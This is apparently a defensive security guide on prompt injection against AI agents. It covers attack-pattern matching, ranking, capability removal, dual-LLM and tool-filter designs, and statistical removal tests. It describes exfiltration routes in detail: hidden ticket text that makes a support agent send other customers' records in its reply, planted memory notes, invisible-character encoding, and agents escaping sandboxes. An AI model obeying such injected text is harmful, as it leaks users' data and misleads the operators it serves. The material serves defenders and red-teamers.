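This table leaves out what the attacker gains from each attack. The full search adds those gains in later rounds. For example, an internal reporting agent with only d and g matches only P4 at first. If the open page accepts prompts and displays the answers, the search adds u and m, and the agent then also matches P1 and P5.

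### False matches

*Auditable Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check before deployment can flag a likely gap but cannot prove that a violation will occur. A match can be a false positive if the agent has the tools but no session combines them. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* notes that the three conditions for theft tend to appear together in a single agent run.

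Suppose the support agent answers tickets in one kind of session and prepares customer reports in another. The ticket sessions cannot open customer records, and the report sessions cannot read tickets. P1 is then a false match, but P2 remains a true match because an attacker can use a ticket to plant a note in memory that a report session reads later.

This kind of false match shows up in the agent's logs, where ticket reading and customer lookups never occur in the same session. But logs cover only what users have asked for so far, so the analyst should also request both in a test session and check that the software refuses. If it refuses, the analyst can replace u and d with a condition that requires both in one session, as in the GitHub record.

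An approval step is a weaker reason to dismiss a match, because the agent still has the capability. Zhao and colleagues describe such steps as features of particular deployments, not as reliable defences. The analyst should keep the match and note the approval step beside it. The approval log should contain an entry for every message the agent has sent, and a missing entry means the agent can bypass approval.

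An agent can match an attack pattern even if the attack has a low success rate. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of real tools that each had the three abilities needed for theft, and tried each chain ten times. One chain never worked. It required the agent to read a web page, look up a work plan and then publish the plan as the name of a folder in an online music collection. The researchers think the tools were too unrelated for the model to combine them naturally. But the agent could make all three calls, so another prompt might succeed.

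### Missed matches

The folder name in that chain is also an outbound channel that few people would list. Other chains sent data out through a Notion page and an issue in the project tracker Linear. To find unlisted channels, an analyst can give the agent a harmless marker string, ask it to save or send the string with every tool that accepts text, and look for the marker from an outsider's account. The analyst may also find an unexpected destination in network logs, but these won't help if the agent runs on its provider's servers.

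The match can also become wrong after the review if someone adds a connector. The analyst can detect this by comparing the current tool list with the one from the review. An existing connector can change too. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool is the same one the operator approved. The paper recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) of each approved tool definition. A hash reveals a changed description, but the supplier of a remote tool can change its code without changing the description.

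A match is hardest to see when two agents together have all the capabilities an attack needs, but neither has them all alone. Suppose a triage agent reads customers' tickets and passes summaries to an account agent, which can open customer records and send email. The triage agent has u but not d or m. The account agent has d and m, and its operator has not listed u because the agent never reads tickets. An instruction hidden in a ticket can survive in the summary and reach the account agent, so theft is possible, but matching each agent separately misses it.

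Thoughtworks warned in 2025 that agents can reach the lethal trifecta this way when they communicate with one another. The analyst can catch this by treating everything the triage agent writes as text that outsiders can influence, which gives the account agent u and produces the match. These links appear in logs of messages between agents. They can also be indirect, as when one agent saves files to a folder that another reads, so the analyst should compare the writers and readers of every data store.

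### When to repeat the match

An operator should repeat the match after any of these changes:

- someone adds or updates a tool, connector or skill;
- a credential gains permissions, or a new group of people can write to a source;
- someone changes an approval setting or opens a management page to more people;
- the agent starts exchanging messages or files with another agent;
- the catalogue gains a new pattern, in which case only that pattern needs checking.

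Replacing the model does not change the result, but it is a reason to repeat any tests of how often the attacks succeed.

Regular checks are also necessary, because some of these changes may go unnoticed. Agent Scan can rescan machines in the background at set intervals. This covers the components on them, but someone still has to check whether customers' emails have started going into the ticket system.

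### Ranking the matches

The support agent matches three patterns and the coding agent, as first listed, matches one. The support agent's three matches overlap heavily, because any agent with the capabilities for P2 also has those for P1 and P5, so the higher count does not make it three times as dangerous. Splitting theft into ten patterns in the catalogue would also raise the count without any change to the agent.

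Counting tool sequences is no better. An agent with five tools that read outside text, four that read private data and three that send data out has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible leak flows. A fourth sending tool raises the count to 80, even if it sends data to the same people as the other three.

The analyst should rank by severity first, considering what the attacker would obtain or damage, who would suffer and whether anyone could undo it. This depends on what is in the agent's environment, which the letters do not show. A leak of customers' medical records is worse than a leak of draft product names, although both are P1.

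The next question is how much effort the attack takes. An attack that only requires a stranger to email a support address is easier than one that requires getting a tool installed first. Snyk suggests considering who can reach the flow, which privileges it involves and which controls already apply. Measured success rates also help in judging the effort. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email worked in eight of ten trials. When they tried it on other models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs.

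The software around the model can also affect whether an attack works. With two of the three prompts, GPT-4.1 leaked data in four of five attempts in the coding agent Codex and in none in Cursor. The researchers did not adapt the prompts to each model, so the zeros are weak evidence that a persistent attacker would fail.

When assessors record evidence of real use, they should distinguish between attacks by criminals, demonstrations on real products and laboratory tests. This evidence can move a match up the list, but a lack of known attacks should not remove one, because victims may not notice or report a leak.

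The ranking for the two invented agents might look like this. The coding agent's three matches share a row because an attacker who can run commands on the laptop can also steal files and send messages.

| Rank | Match | Harm | What the attacker has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding agent: P3, with P1 and P5 | Control of a developer's laptop and its keys | File a public bug report | Demonstrations on Devin and Manus |
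| 2 | Support agent: P1 | Leak of customer records | Send a ticket | Demonstrations on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Superhuman |
| 3 | Support agent: P2 | Leaks that continue in later sessions | Send a ticket that the agent saves, retrieves and acts on | Demonstration on ChatGPT |
| 4 | Support agent: P5 | False messages from the company's account | Send a ticket | AgentForger's messages to colleagues, sent by another route |

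This order depends on how the agents are deployed. If the coding agent ran in a sealed container with no keys and no network access, x would no longer imply d or m, and its remaining match, P3, would drop to the bottom. If the support agent could open only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, P1 would give that customer little new information, and the false messages might become the more serious problem.

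## Removing a capability and testing the result

An operator who fixes ranked matches one at a time may do unnecessary work, because removing one capability can break several patterns at once.

### The smallest removal

The aim is to find the smallest set of capabilities whose removal leaves the agent matching no attack pattern. The support agent matches theft (P1), delayed theft through memory (P2) and unwanted messages (P5). All three require reading untrusted text (u) and sending messages that outsiders can read (m), so removing either capability eliminates all three matches. Removing access to private data (d) eliminates the matches with P1 and P2 but leaves P5. Removing the ability to write to memory (w) or to read it later (r) eliminates only the match with P2.

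Finding a set of capabilities whose removal blocks every attack pattern is a hitting set problem, because the set must contain at least one capability from each pattern's requirement. If a requirement contains alternatives joined by OR, the set must block every alternative. With n removable capabilities, there are 2ⁿ sets to check. Twenty capabilities give about a million sets, which a computer can check quickly.

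The analyst has to repeat the full search after each removal, because a remaining capability can imply the one that was removed. Deleting m from the coding agent's list has no effect while its shell (x) can still upload files. Removing either x or u breaks all three of the coding agent's matches.

Removing the smallest set of capabilities may disrupt the work most. A support agent that can't read tickets or can't answer them has no purpose. The operator can instead score each capability by how much its removal would disrupt the work, and look for the set with the lowest total. Removing d would stop both thefts, which ranked above the false messages, but employees would have to look up customers' orders themselves. Most operators will first try to narrow a capability, keeping the part they need.

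### The reply-to-author trap

An obvious way to narrow m is to let the support agent reply only to the person who wrote the ticket. This stops a ticket from making the agent write to third parties, but it does not prevent theft, because the attacker may have written the ticket. For example, he could ask about a delivery and include hidden text that makes the agent search other customers' records and send him the results in its permitted reply.

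*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the same problem in an email assistant. Hidden text in an attacker's email could make the assistant look up sensitive information and encode it in the user's reply with invisible characters, so even a careful user who read the draft might approve it.

The restriction prevents theft only if the agent also cannot open any records other than the author's own. The reply then contains only what the author is already allowed to see, provided the company has checked who the author is. Ordinary software should use the customer's login to select the records, because if the model supplies the customer number, injected text can change it.

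Memory shared between customers would undo both limits. An attacker could plant a note that makes the agent give other customers false payment details in the replies it is permitted to send them. The note could also make the agent save details from those customers' tickets, which the attacker would collect by submitting another ticket. The agent therefore also needs a separate memory for each customer.

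### Withholding tools for each task

An agent rarely needs all its tools for one request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence based on this fact, called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the model names the tools it needs for the user's request, and the software withholds the others. An agent asked to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading mail and loses the one for sending it. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying bills and managing email, and 629 test cases that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal.

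With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. The paper gives two figures for the success rate of the same injected message without a defence, 47.7% and 57.7%. The filter worked well because many of the user's tasks only required reading, while the attacks required changing or sending something.

In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. An agent paying a bill, for example, needs a payment tool, which an attacker also needs to steal money. The filter also fails if the agent can't choose its tools in advance because each step depends on the previous result. If the user gives several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can inject instructions to wait for a task that requires the right tool.

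*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) retested the filter and found 6.5% attack success with no loss of usefulness. The paper's own method derives a plan from the user's request alone and checks each tool call against it. This cut attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool the plan had left out. Stricter versions reduced attack success to 4.3% and 2.0%, but apparently interfered further with harmless tasks.

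A permitted tool can still do harm if the attacker controls what the agent passes to it. *ToolFence* (2026) found that tool filtering stopped some attacks that needed another tool, but remained vulnerable to attacks that changed the values passed to an allowed tool. In one test, restricting the choice of tool blocked only 31 of 285 unauthorised requests. Permissions must therefore also limit values such as the recipient and the amount.

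An action may fall outside the agent's task even when its values are correct. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an invoice agent that renews an expiring subscription so it can continue working. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

Software can issue task-scoped permissions when it assigns the work, because an agent's task arrives as text that a computer can read. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should hold as agents become more capable, since an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received.

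### Splitting a session

Some tasks need the web at the start and private data at the end. Meta describes a one-way switch that lets an agent do both in one session and stay within the Rule of Two:

1. The agent starts with untrusted input (A) and communication (C). It can browse the web but has no access to internal systems.
2. The software turns off communication.
3. The software opens the internal systems. The agent now has sensitive access (B) and still has A, because the web text remains in its context.

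Communication must stay off for the rest of the session, because turning it back on would let an agent that has read both a stranger's text and private data send that data out.

Meta mentions only disabling communication, but C also covers changing state. With communication disabled, text from a malicious page could still make the agent alter internal records, so the agent should have read-only access to them. The program that displays the agent's answers also must not load external images.

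How much the switch limits an agent depends on the order of its tasks. An agent could collect competitors' prices and then compare them with the company's own, but it could not return to the web for a missing price or email the comparison, so a person would have to send it. Carrying the agent's notes into a new session would not help, because the notes may contain the attacker's text. The switch also doesn't suit the support agent, which has to reply after reading the customer's record.

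### Restricting destinations

An agent that must send data can sometimes be limited to a short list of approved destinations. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that with a complete list, an agent may no longer have all three parts of the trifecta. But an agent that does research can't work with a tight list, and someone has to update the list for every new service.

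A list also fails if an attacker can collect data at an approved address, as with Superhuman and Google Forms. McKerchar's stronger alternative is a "sealed" tool. The agent chooses a named operation and fills in a few fields. A separate process holds the credential, builds the request and sends it to a fixed address. The agent can't redirect the request, but it is limited to operations that someone has defined. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole arrangement. A sealed tool would not prevent misuse of a defined operation, such as issuing an unjustified refund.

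Any method of removing a capability has to cover every route to it. Pirch and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds one channel restricted can choose another. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw filtered web browsing, messaging, shell commands and other traffic uniformly.

### Separating the reader from the actor

A developer can also divide the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

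| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results | Requests that nobody planned for fail |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content passed to a tool, such as the body of an email | The agent can't change course when a result calls for it |
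| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | The task must divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text; a model with tools handles the output without seeing it | Corrupt that output | The model with tools can't respond to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside text | Corrupt the content the program handles | The model must know the format of each result in advance |
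| Context minimisation | The software drops the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step | The answer can't draw on details of the request |

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses the code-then-execute design. The model proposes actions, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to run them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL remains reasonably useful only if it has a written description of what every tool returns, because the model writes its program before seeing any results. The paper presents this work as a modest, one-time job. For most operators, a larger obstacle is that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM design, according to McKerchar.

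A plan offers this protection only if software enforces it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compared agents that planned first with agents that decided step by step, testing four models with 500 attacks each in both designs. On average, 79.05% of attacks succeeded against the planners and 90.55% against the step-by-step agents. The plans were only guidance, so an injection could still cause the model to depart from them.

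The support agent could use a version of the dual-LLM design. A model without tools would read the ticket and return only an order number and a category from a fixed list. Software would check both before passing them to the model that opens records and writes replies. That model would no longer read untrusted text, so it would lose u. An attacker could still enter someone else's order number, so access would still have to be limited to the ticket author's own records. Customers with unusual problems would get a poor answer or wait for a person.

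### Human approval

An approval requirement lets an agent keep a capability but requires a person to approve certain uses of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to be a light burden when users review emails on a desktop computer and a much heavier one when they work by voice. They also warn against exempting messages to coworkers. The exemption might keep data inside the company, but it would let an attacker use the agent to send an employee a false request.

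McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person to approve rare, irreversible ones. Each approval should apply to only one request, so the agent can't reuse it. Waiting for approval adds a delay of seconds to minutes, and someone has to be available. People who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading, so the capability stays in the inventory.

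### Running the removal test

A removal test checks both the written precondition and the operator's attempt to remove the capability. The tester works on a copy of the agent with harmless planted data:

1. Run the attack against the full configuration until it has succeeded several times.
2. Remove one capability, leave everything else unchanged and run the attack again.
3. Restore the capability and confirm that the attack works again.
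4. Repeat this for each capability in the requirement, clearing the agent's memory between trials.

For the support agent, the records predict these results:

| Capability removed | P1: theft | P2: delayed theft | P5: unwanted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| u | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| d | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| m | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
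| w or r | Possible | Impossible | Possible |

If an attack succeeds even once where the table lists it as impossible, the stated precondition is wrong, provided the capability was really removed. Suppose the tester removes the email tool and the planted data still reaches an outside account. If the data travelled through an image in the agent's answer, the analyst should add that route to the precondition. If the agent sent an email through its shell, the capability was not fully removed.

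Failures provide weaker evidence. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 trials, the limit p is 4.9%. An attack that works one time in 20 could therefore fail in all 60 trials, yet an attacker who used it in 200 emails would expect about ten successes. Lowering p to 1% takes about 300 trials.

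The result also depends on how well the attack worked before the removal. If it succeeded in only 1% of trials with the full configuration, 60 failures in a row would occur 55% of the time even if the removal had done nothing. Testers should therefore use a model that readily obeys injected text, even if the deployed agent uses a more resistant one.

To remove the model's choice from the comparison, Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, recorded each tool request a model made and resubmitted it unchanged under different permissions. The experiment covered 128 scenarios and five model configurations. After the models had read the injected text, a broad credential let harmful requests through in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid cases, depending on the model. Three systems that limited permissions to the task let none through. Because Hagverdiyev had written the correct permissions for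 each task, the result doesn't show that software can work out those limits, only that it can enforce them. Replaying a request also tests only the route the request used.

The tester should measure the agent's usefulness before and after the removal, on tasks without an attack. Usefulness measured under attack can be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the user's task needs. When the injected text replaces the contents of a bill, the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker.

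### Refusals and adapted attacks

An attack may also fail because the model does not follow the injected instructions. In a small trial in *Least-Privilege Auditing*, a newer agent with no added defence read the injected text in all 20 runs and never followed it. Its tools would still have allowed the attack, so an analyst who attributed the failures to a missing capability would be wrong, and the attack could succeed if the operator changed the model or the attacker found better wording. Twenty failures in 20 runs are also consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%.

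The tester can tell the two apart by making the tool request directly. If the request works, the agent has the capability, however often the model declines to use it. Training a model to hold back doesn't remove the capability either. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid using more authority than its task required. Excess use of authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, but they conclude that the training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes.

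A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. McKerchar reports that human testers got past all 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. AgentDojo's documentation warns against judging a defence by the benchmark's default attacks alone. *AutoDojo* (2026) addresses this by optimising injections automatically and comparing them with AgentDojo's standard attack across ten defences.

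After removing a capability, the tester has to adapt the attack's route as well as its wording. If the email tool has been removed, an injection that asks for it will fail, so the tester should look for something else that could carry the same data, such as a calendar invitation, a public comment or a file name.

### How much depends on the design and how much on the model

*Agent-Fence*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, compared eight agent designs running the same model. The tests used 91 research questions and 14 classes of attack, introduced gradually over a conversation. A "security break" could be an unauthorised tool call, a corrupted goal or a wrong answer traceable to the attack. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT.

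Puppala and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in designs with broader tools, more retries and weaker separation between planning, memory and tools. The designs therefore differed in capability as well as in how the loop works. When they removed persistent memory from two of the designs, successful attacks using retrieval poisoning and manipulated planning fell by up to 35%. Many of these attacks still worked without persistent memory, so it helped them but was not a precondition for either class.

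The paper's labels usefully distinguish an attack that a design makes impossible from one that rarely works, but they are inconsistent with its reported success rates. A tick means that an attack class succeeded at least 30% of the time. All eight designs have a tick for direct prompt injection, yet the paper reports an average success rate below 20% for that class. An analyst should check a design's interfaces before copying any label from the table.

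In their June 2026 assessment, Hofer and colleagues kept the environment the same and changed the model. They paired five user tasks with four attacks in each of AgentDojo's four environments, making 80 pairs. An attacking model wrote injections, a second model scored the target's response, and the program kept improving the best injections. They made four separate attempts to produce an injection and tested each resulting injection six times.

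The best method's average success rate was 4.7% against GPT-5, compared with 45.2% against Qwen3-4B. A persistent attacker could exploit many more of GPT-5's tasks than this average suggests, because the method worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of its task pairs. Success also depended on the attacker's model. When GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5 wrote the injections, the method's success rate against GPT-5 fell to 0.4%.

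The gap between the two models is nearly tenfold, while the gap between the agent designs is less than twofold. This doesn't prove that the model matters more, because the studies used different attacks and counted success differently, and Hofer and colleagues compared a very small model with a much stronger one. An operator should expect changing either the model or the agent design to alter how often attacks work.

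### When the agent needs every capability

The strongest case against relying on removal is that people want agents that can read their data, understand messages from outside and take action. McKerchar calls the resulting danger the "architectural cost of usefulness" and says companies have abandoned trials of agents after restricting them too heavily. Requiring approval doesn't fully solve the problem, and Meta concedes that it can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. If current models almost always refuse injected instructions, an operator may reasonably ask why the agent should lose a useful tool.

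Nobody can put a firm limit on how often a model will fail. If the 720 failed attempts against Anthropic's auto mode were independent trials, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%, and a real attacker can write a scenario that the testers did not try. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Enforced removal of a capability does set a limit, because an agent with no route to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever text it reads.

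Removing a capability can also fail. McKerchar cites agents that escaped their sandboxes, and an operator may overlook a channel. But these faults are in ordinary software, where a tester can find one, fix it, and repeat the same request to check the fix.

The case for removing a capability is strongest when its misuse would cause severe harm and the agent seldom needs it. A support agent that issues two refunds a week can leave them to a person with little extra work. But the agent reads and answers tickets all day, so the operator has to keep those capabilities and accept some risk that an injection will succeed. Limiting the agent to the ticket author's own records and giving it a separate memory for each customer would keep most of its usefulness, and a successful injection would then expose little that the attacker could not already see.
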